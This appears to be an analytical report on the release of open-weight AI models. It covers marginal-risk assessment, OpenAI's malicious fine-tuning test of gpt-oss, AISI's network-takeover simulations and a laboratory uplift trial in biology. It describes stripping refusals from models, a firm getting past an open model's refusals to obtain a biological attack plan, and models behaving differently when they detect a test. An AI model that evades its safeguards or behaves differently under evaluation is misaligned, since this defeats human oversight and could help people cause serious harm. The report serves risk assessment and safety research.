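| Meta, Superintelligence Scaling Framework | Thresholds for "the most severe risks" | A model must meet them before release |

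OpenAI assigns levels based on what a model can do and then applies safeguards, whereas Meta's 2026 reports rated the risk that remained with safeguards in place. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level for release in Meta AI, the company's assistant. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* rated a version with stronger reasoning as "moderate or lower risk", again when deployed within Meta AI. Neither conclusion covers releasing the weights, because most of those safeguards would not apply to a downloaded copy.

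Like the test Amodei proposed, OpenAI's High threshold restricts open models more than closed ones. A closed model that reaches it can still be released with safeguards, but an open model would need safeguards that an attacker could not remove with further training.

### The marginal-risk method

Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" implies a comparison with other tools, as does the idea of marginal risk in the Stanford brief of 2023. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed this kind of comparison into a method for assessing marginal risk. The 25 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including Hugging Face and Meta. They borrowed from threat modelling in computer security and asked for six steps:

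1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, with what resources and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Criminals were sending fraudulent emails long before a language model could write one.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt, including by using AI themselves.
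6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to one earlier study in each of seven areas of misuse, including phishing, disinformation, voice-cloning scams and biological weapons. Six were incomplete. The group said these six studies did not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, but added that being incomplete did not make them wrong.

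The group also tried the method on two threats, with one result in favour of open models and one against. It found a low marginal risk from the automatic discovery of software flaws, since attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. It found a considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open image models ran on an ordinary phone or laptop, people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and nobody had a good defence against models already in circulation.

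The assessment of software flaws dates from February 2024 and should not be assumed to hold in 2026. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that stronger models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. The group wrote these assumptions down at the time, so later readers can check whether they still hold.

The biological risk from releasing a model depends on what would otherwise stop an attacker. An open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for an attack. They add that information might not be the main obstacle. A test that covers only information could therefore overstate the danger, or understate it if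 the model can also give practical help in the laboratory.

Test results also depend heavily on the baseline. A new model may offer much more help than a search engine, moderately more than the same developer's hosted service, and almost no more than a rival model already on Hugging Face. All three comparisons are legitimate, and they can support different decisions. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe, because its filters may fail.

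The method cannot determine whether a model should be released, because it cannot weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the drawbacks of withholding the model. It also covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous someone could make the model by modifying it after downloading it. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, but the researchers thought the main risk came from people who modify the model.

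The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a finished model but not build one as capable from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they altered gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release. They made one version that almost never refused requests and others that specialised in biology or hacking. They called this malicious fine-tuning and did not release the altered weights.

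Most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for steps that might hold up an attacker, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. For one new set, scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves and could not find online, then added errors. Twelve scientists with doctorates answered one question on each of 52 procedures to provide a human baseline. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests.

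The researchers compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to see what it would add to the open-weight models already available. They also compared it with a closed model, OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to estimate what an attacker might get from o3 by evading its safeguards.

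The released model scored zero on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it always declined to answer. The version with its refusals removed scored above the experts' approximate 20%. It still fell short of the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, but lost to it on the other internal biology tests. It averaged about the same as o3 in SecureBio's tests, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with web access.

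The extra training improved the model's hacking little. The researchers tested it on five simulated computer networks and on "capture the flag" contests, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level contests, the specialised model's score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. Many failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches, not because it lacked hacking knowledge.

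Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added at most a small amount of new biological capability and that the marginal risk was small. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The researchers did not give the rival open models the same hostile training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But they may have underestimated the danger of gpt-oss in other ways, because their training dataset was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were simpler than those a patient attacker might assemble.

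The use of o3 as a ceiling is harder to assess. By then OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Matching o3 meant matching a model below the High threshold, but the study gives no figure for how far below it o3 was. The study is therefore stronger evidence of how the tested model compares with others than of how close it is to being dangerous.

### Muse Spark Open and the Chinese releases

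When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it announced that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The announcement included no scores. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised that a full evaluation report would follow soon.

Meta also wrote that the results showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". Those safeguards are a property of the model as Meta trained it. The announcement omits three things an outsider would need to judge the release by the standard of the gpt-oss study: the scores after hostile fine-tuning, the models Meta compared them with, and the pass mark.

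Evaluations of the closed Muse models cannot show what happens once outsiders have a model's weights, though they may indicate roughly what a related model can do. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the catastrophic risks named in the company's framework, including chemical and biological weapons and cybersecurity, for a model that customers use through Meta's assistant or its API.

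Chinese developers published less about their tests than OpenAI did, at least in 2025. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, of the think tank Centre for Future Generations, write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks after gpt-oss but presented no comparable evaluations. The researchers allow that the companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders could only take their word for it. Chinese institutions do work on the subject. The bibliography of *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes a technical report on frontier risks from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, but a research institute's study of risk is not a developer's test of its own model before release.

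The lack of published tests has become more important as Chinese models have improved. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Beam (from the American company Reflection), more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. Those models are the baseline for measuring marginal risk, so a developer that wants to know how much risk its own release adds has to test other companies' models as well, as OpenAI did.

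### The moving baseline

If developers compare each new model only with the latest public one, small increases in risk can add up over several releases. Suppose a certain type of attack succeeds 10% of the time with the best public model, and developers agree that each new release may raise this by at most 3 percentage points over the last one. If each of the next five releases adds 2 points, all five stay within the limit, but the attack then succeeds 20% of the time.

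| Release | Attack success | Increase over the last release | Increase over the original 10% | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2 points | 2 points | Passes |
| 2 | 14% | 2 points | 4 points | Passes |
| 3 | 16% | 2 points | 6 points | Passes |
| 4 | 18% | 2 points | 8 points | Passes |
| 5 | 20% | 2 points | 10 points | Passes |

All five releases pass, but the attack's success rate has doubled from 10% to 20%. This can happen even if the releases come from five companies that each honestly report a small effect. If the rule had measured the increase from the original 10%, it would have stopped the second release.

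Measurement error makes the problem worse. Wallace and colleagues report that the uncertainty on some of their tests was several percentage points wide. A developer could find no significant difference from the previous model five times in a row, even if the true figure rose by 2 points each time.

They themselves warned that a series of open releases could push capabilities up to High or Critical without any single clear jump. Their remedy was to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's April 2025 framework did this for biology by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. A fixed date stops the baseline from drifting, but the comparison becomes less relevant over time to developers deciding whether to release a model, because the tools of 2021 are long out of date.

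### When an equal model is already public

Defenders of a release answer that the baseline moves because the models already available change. They argue that if an attacker can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another protects nobody. It only keeps the new model from researchers and businesses, and leaves the market to whoever published first. Muse Spark Open fits this argument fairly well on general capability, since Lambert describes it as competing with Chinese models that had been available for months.

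The argument holds only if the two models are equal in the ways that matter for misuse. General benchmark scores can't show this, because a model that is average at most things could be unusually good at biology or unusually easy to retrain. The model also has to run on hardware that the attacker can get.

Even then, a public model can justify releasing only a model that is no more capable. In the invented example, the developers of the 12% and 14% models each raised the level, so neither could justify its release by pointing to the model before it, and each needed some other justification. If every developer had only matched what was already public, the figure would have stayed at 10%.

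Developers sometimes extend the argument to models that do not exist yet, claiming that someone else will soon publish an equal one. This version is much weaker. Two companies with equally strong unpublished models could each cite the other, and both could release weights that neither would have released alone. The expected rival model may also be late, and a six-month delay can be valuable if defenders use it to repair software.

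In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would have to confirm that the risks had changed and say publicly that it was making an adjustment. These conditions at least make the company state its reasons, but the provision still shows that the least careful developer can influence the standards of the others.

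### Who checks the result

The company that wants to release a model usually also designs the test, runs it and interprets the results. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss relied on "a moving target" and internal frameworks, and had no external oversight. Two outside organisations did contribute to the test. SecureBio ran part of it, and METR, which measures AI capabilities, gave feedback, but neither oversaw OpenAI's decision.

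SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes outside tests of several versions of a closed OpenAI model, including one without any biological safeguards. SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It had found that an early version, with the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests about evading screening, which earlier models had usually refused. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request, and released the model on November 17.

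The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so customers of the hosted service would probably have been protected anyway. An open-weight model would have been released with the weakness, so outside testing before release matters more for open weights than for closed ones. Even so, SecureBio had only 18 days between first access and its final report.

Zuckerberg has promised something similar for Meta. According to InfoCom's *Ο Zuckerberg προειδοποιεί κατά της συγκέντρωσης ισχύος στην εποχή της AI* (2026), he plans independent oversight of Meta's release decisions and suggests that developers give governments intermediate versions of models during training. But he prefers "close proactive collaboration" to "a rigid process and review timeline", according to Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). President Trump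 had ordered a voluntary review process that June, and his administration missed its own August 1 deadline for announcing the details.

Independent testers need questions that models haven't seen. Developers can train on widely distributed tests, deliberately or by accident, and a model that has seen the answers will look more capable than it is. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that DualChem's questions had to be new to every model, so the data stays private. OpenAI took the same precaution in one of its newer biology tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how the company collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the results would support. However, keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are any good.

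### Whether a test can prove that an ability is absent

A single success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester prompted it badly, supplied poor tools or stopped too soon. Some recent models can also tell a test from ordinary use, and may behave differently when they do.

Testers can miss a capability if they run a task too few times. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model solves a hacking task once in 200 independent attempts. A tester who runs it 12 times will see no success about 94% of the time and may conclude that the model cannot do the task. An attacker who runs it 500 times, and can tell when it has worked, will succeed about 92% of the time. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional contests. They thought so many tries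 might be practical for someone searching copied software for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who wanted to remain unnoticed on a live system.

Negative results are more convincing when the model fails at an easier task that the dangerous one requires. A model that cannot find its way around a small simulated network is unlikely to take over a large real one. Wallace and colleagues treated poor results on their hacking tests as strong evidence that the model lacked key skills, but did not take good results as proof that it had reached High.

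Even this kind of evidence can become outdated, because better software around the model might reduce several of the observed failures, such as poor handling of time limits and tools. A developer that repeats its tests after publishing the weights may find that its earlier conclusion no longer holds, but it cannot withdraw the weights.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it had not ruled this out. It treated the model as High as a precaution and added safeguards. For a hosted product, such caution means more filtering and some wrongly refused questions. A developer that applied the same rule to an open-weight model would have to withhold the weights on a suspicion, which is why closed and open developers disagree so sharply over how much doubt about a model's safety should justify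 restricting it.

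## What current models can do in hacking and biology

What current models can do is less certain in biology than in hacking. Hacking is fairly easy to test because a computer can serve as the target and record whether an attack worked, and a tester can repeat the attack many times. A realistic biology test needs people, a laboratory and months of work. As a result, the evidence on hacking is plentiful and recent, while the best evidence on biology concerns models from mid-2025.

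### From short exercises to whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release, has measured models' hacking ability since 2023. It first asked them questions in a chat window, then moved on to capture-the-flag contests, which it grades by how much experience a person would need to complete them. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. That year, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time.

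A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking tasks for Mythos Preview, the closed model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026.

Contests of this kind test one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which is also closed.

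AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network from the start. AISI does not say in its account whether any of Anthropic's safeguards were active. The model finished the attack, so any that were active did not prevent it. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected better results with a larger budget.

Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure tells us little about its ability to attack the industrial part. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

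Ten attempts are too few to compare two versions of a model precisely. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as 3 successes against 6 more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence that it had improved. Such an improvement also means that a test result applies only to the version tested, and a developer may have a stronger version of the same model a few weeks later.

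Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has also completed The Last Ones, in 1 of 10 attempts. The most capable closed models had succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, reached step 11. The single success proves that a model anyone can download can complete The Last Ones, but Kimi K3's true success rate is very uncertain and could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. NIST concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone directs it and gives it a way in.

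A developer cannot easily keep a model from learning to hack by leaving hacking out of its training. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision. Customers pay for these abilities in both open and closed models.

### How fast hacking ability is growing

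AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can do. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, which is almost threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

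These figures are approximate. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the test could not measure the limit of its ability. AISI also capped each task at 2.5 million tokens to keep old and new models comparable, which understates what the newer models can do.

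Gary Marcus saw Mythos as close to the existing trend, and some data supports him. Using METR's figures on general software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos and 4 months with it. The jump was larger on AISI's own hacking tasks, but AISI could not tell whether the two new models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Marcus's point is a good answer to people who described Mythos as a sudden leap, but a weaker reason to relax about releasing such a model. When ability doubles every four or five months, a model that fits the trend exactly may still be the first that can take over a company's network, and defenders have to deal with that ability whether or not anyone predicted it.

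### Zero Energy

The Last Ones had an obvious weakness as a test because its builders had deliberately left a route for the attacker to find. AISI spent five months on a harder network with no planted route, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the reviewers found no complete route to the goal. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would reach the goal, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

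In test results that AISI published on December 1, 2026, two OpenAI models gained administrative control of a simulated company's research systems. AISI had given each model that objective, but no further guidance or login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished; an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 78%, but even that would be slightly better than the best result on the easier network, The Last Ones, which was 7 of 10.

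| Model | Weights | Simulated network | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Closed | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Closed | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Zero Energy | None |
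| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a successful run typically took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours at a cost of $429. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. When the models met something unfamiliar, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This behaviour had not occurred on any of AISI's earlier networks.

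OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off in these tests, so the results measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI has access to the model in this form, and so would a thief who copied the weights, but the results don't measure what customers can do with the public version.

AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models start further inside the company's network than intended, with access to internal systems that should have been behind other machines. This makes the result weaker evidence about breaking in from outside. The error matters less for the later steps, because the models still had no login details and had to work out the rest of the route themselves. AISI plans to fix the error and run separate tests from outside and inside the network.

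Other features of the test made the attack easier. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies now use. But AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" in a blog post that The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes. It thought more computing time, better software around the model or a human guide could each have improved them.

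### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking in February 2026. In August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the first model to reach that level. A model is Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

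Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it made a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI was disclosing these to the software's maintainers.

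OpenAI also had experts direct Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In each, the model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The benchmark results are for the version OpenAI planned to offer approved security workers under a programme called Daybreak Blue, which permits more than the ordinary product.

The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", while the published account describes in detail only one browser, one operating system and the benchmarks. These are difficult targets, and a model that can break them can probably break much else, but OpenAI relied on its own judgement to extend these examples to "many" systems. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested the model on a broader sample of 226 challenges built on real systems. Astra solved 86 (38%),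 and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

OpenAI has mixed incentives when it rates a model Critical. The rating obliges the company to add safeguards, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. But a reputation for building dangerously powerful models can attract customers and investors, which is why LeCun and others distrust such announcements. AISI does not sell models, so its results on Zero Energy are harder to dismiss as advertising.

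### What the simulations leave out

No one was defending the networks in these tests, which is the best argument against drawing large conclusions from them. The Last Ones had no security staff or defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy added automated protection on each machine, but still had nobody monitoring the network. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation. He added, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that it was not evidence that a model could evade "a capable security operations team".

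An attack that lasts 15 hours gives such a team time to notice it, but many organisations have no such team. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Skilled criminals already break into well-protected companies, so a test showing that a model can do the same does not show how much it would help them. The models probably add more risk by making attacks more numerous than by putting harder targets within reach. Experts are scarce and expensive, but anyone with unrestricted access to GPT-6.2 Astra could start another run for the price of a few hours of a consultant's time.

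Sceptics also point out that cheaper models sometimes find the same flaws as a restricted one, and argue that restricting the stronger model may achieve little if an open model can reproduce its published discoveries. But reproducing a discovery can be easier than making it, because a tester who knows where the flaw is can show the model the right piece of code, and finding that piece among millions of lines is often most of the work. Kimi K3's run through The Last Ones is better evidence that open models have caught up with some of Mythos's abilities, because the model had to find its own way through the network.

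Some evidence comes from real systems rather than simulations. AISI set several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a real system. For under £150, one model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. OpenAI's agents had already entered Hugging Face's production systems in July.

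Criminals and hostile states also use AI. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, and Engadget describes an attack that kept some of the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days. These cases show that attackers find AI tools useful, but they are poor evidence about open weights in particular. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a translated email to a fully automated intrusion, and the term applies equally to open and closed models.

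### The laboratory trial of 2025

Models have long done well on written biology tests, and the British government's summary of December 2025 put them ahead of researchers with doctorates on scientific knowledge. But making a pathogen also requires laboratory work, where many steps depend on manual skill and on recognising when something looks wrong.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help with that part. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The companies' safety classifiers, which normally screen for dangerous requests,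 were off.

The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that stand in for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the product was a harmless virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

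The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that this comparison can rule out only a very large effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The results are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6.

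Other measures favoured the group with AI, though mostly by small or uncertain amounts. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people with AI reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main comparison proved too weak, so the estimate is more a reason for further study than a firm result.

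Records of the participants' activity help explain why the benefit was modest. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but often supplied the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants who used the models more did no better on the cell task than those who used them less. Of the participants with AI, 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to examine.

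The government's December 2025 summary, by contrast, describes models as helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. The two accounts may be compatible, since Hong and colleagues' results suggest that help varies a great deal from task to task. A model can substantially help someone grow cells and still leave them stuck at the next stage.

### Trained people and later models

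The trial is strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn an ordinary student into a virologist in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about what they could do for someone with training. A novice who receives a wrong DNA sequence cannot recognise the error, while a biologist may spot it and ask again. Hong and colleagues suggest that this could explain why other studies have found AI useful to trained researchers. Trained people also need less help with routine work, so a model may add little there but a good deal on an unfamiliar problem. A trial of novices cannot show which of these effects is larger.

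The models have also changed since the trial, most of which took place before GPT-5 appeared. The DNA task failed partly because of errors that later systems may not make. The researchers mention newer biology tools that reduce such errors, and expect people to get better at using AI. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial was easier in some ways than what an attacker would face. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and they split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Someone acting alone would have to acquire the equipment without attracting attention and carry out the whole process in order. Succeeding in the trial is therefore far from being able to make a weapon, both for the group with AI and for the five people who succeeded using only the internet.

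An average over 153 people is also weak evidence about rare individuals. A government worried about biological attacks wants to know whether AI would enable one more determined and fairly competent person among millions to carry one out, and a trial would need an enormous number of participants to detect that. This is one reason developers base thresholds on many kinds of evidence instead of waiting for a statistically significant result.

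Anthropic has judged that Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, reached its CB-1 threshold, which covers significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which covers new ones. This does not contradict the trial. The model is more than a year newer than most of the models Hong and colleagues tested, and CB-1 concerns people with basic technical training, who start out knowing more than the trial's participants did. A company may also reasonably treat a threshold as reached on less proof than a scientist would want before claiming an effect, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent.

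In autumn 2026 Anthropic reported that it had banned and reported accounts for misusing Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and had used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News. The report is evidence that people seek this kind of help, which some sceptics had doubted. It does not measure uplift, because the quoted phrase describes what the help might be used for, not how far anyone got.

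Developers of open models cannot see the requests people make, so a lack of similar reports about those models doesn't show that nobody tries the same with them. CBS News also describes how the security firm Mindgard got past the refusals of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6, which then offered a detailed plan for a biological attack. This doesn't show that the plan would work, since a model can be confidently wrong about biology, as the participants in Boston discovered.

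### Repairing software and countering a pathogen

Hacking and biology also differ in what happens after an attack becomes possible. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its maintainers can write a fix, test it on copies of the program and send it to every user. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. A model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the maintainers, as the discoveries by Astra and in AISI's project show.

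A patch protects only the people who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. A model like Astra, which got a perfect score on attacks based on known flaws, shortens the time attackers need to exploit that information. Some old equipment cannot be updated, and the NCSC advises replacing it or taking it offline, which may take hospitals and factories years.

Even so, software defence is fast compared with defence against a disease, as Amodei argued in his Anthropic statement. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but trials took most of that year, and manufacturing and delivery to most of the world took much longer. A better model might shorten the design stage, which was already the quickest. It can do little about the weeks it takes to see whether a volunteer is protected, or about the need to deliver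 vaccines physically, which software patches don't have.

Epidemics also cause deaths, which cannot be reversed, whereas a company with good backups can often restore its systems after a cyberattack, though at great expense. Hacking can kill too, for example by disabling a hospital, but most intrusions do not.

Biological attacks are harder to carry out than hacks. A hacker can try thousands of times from a desk and see immediately what worked. Someone working with pathogens needs materials, equipment and skill, may wait days for each result, and could be the first person infected. Hong and colleagues reported completion rates of 5% to 7% in a laboratory that somebody else had set up, which gives some idea of the difficulty. It is reasonable to expect many more AI-assisted hacks than biological attacks, with a small chance that one biological attack does more harm than all the hacks combined.

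The difference affects what a developer gains by waiting. Waiting six months to publish a strong hacking model can be worthwhile if defenders get early access and fix the flaws it would have exposed. Six months would do very little to prepare a population for a new pathogen, so a delay meant to protect people from one would have to last years.

### Which claims of "not yet" still hold

GPT-6 Astra and its successor can take over a protected network in a simulation without human guidance, for a few hundred dollars. These results no longer support the claim that the strongest closed models add too little to hacking to justify any restriction. The claim is still reasonable for weaker models. GLM-5.2 got about a third of the way through a deliberately vulnerable network, and withholding a similar model would protect few people.

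The open-weight model Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network. As of December 2026, no published results showed an open-weight model taking over a hardened network. Haigh expects this to change during 2027, when open models will probably match Astra's abilities.

No test has yet shown a model defeating a competent security team that is watching for it, but this gap in the evidence doesn't show that models would fail. AISI plans to add active defences to its networks. It had expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did, so predictions about the result should be cautious.

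In biology, the evidence that models are "not yet" capable enough is strongest for novices using models from mid-2025. Those models did not make laboratory work easy, and they are unlikely to have improved novices' performance on a typical task by more than about 2.6 times. Anthropic no longer says "not yet" about Opus 5.5 for known weapons and people with some training, though it still does for new weapons. A developer who wants to publish a similarly capable model could not rely on the Boston trial to show that it is safe, because the trial did not test a model that good or people who would know how to use it.

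## Whether safeguards survive the release of weights

AISI ran its hardest hacking test on models whose safeguards OpenAI had turned off. Customers of a hosted model cannot do this, but people who download the weights can remove most safeguards. The risk of releasing a capable model's weights therefore depends partly on which safeguards are built into them and how much work it takes to remove those safeguards.

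### Protections that come with the download

Refusal training is the only one of the usual safeguards that is part of the weights. A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, and a firm that hosts the model for paying users can keep the filters running, but someone with a private copy can leave them out.

Later corrections don't reach private copies either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's closed GPT-4o. Outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

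| Safeguard | Where it works | What happens after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Separate programs | The user can leave them out |
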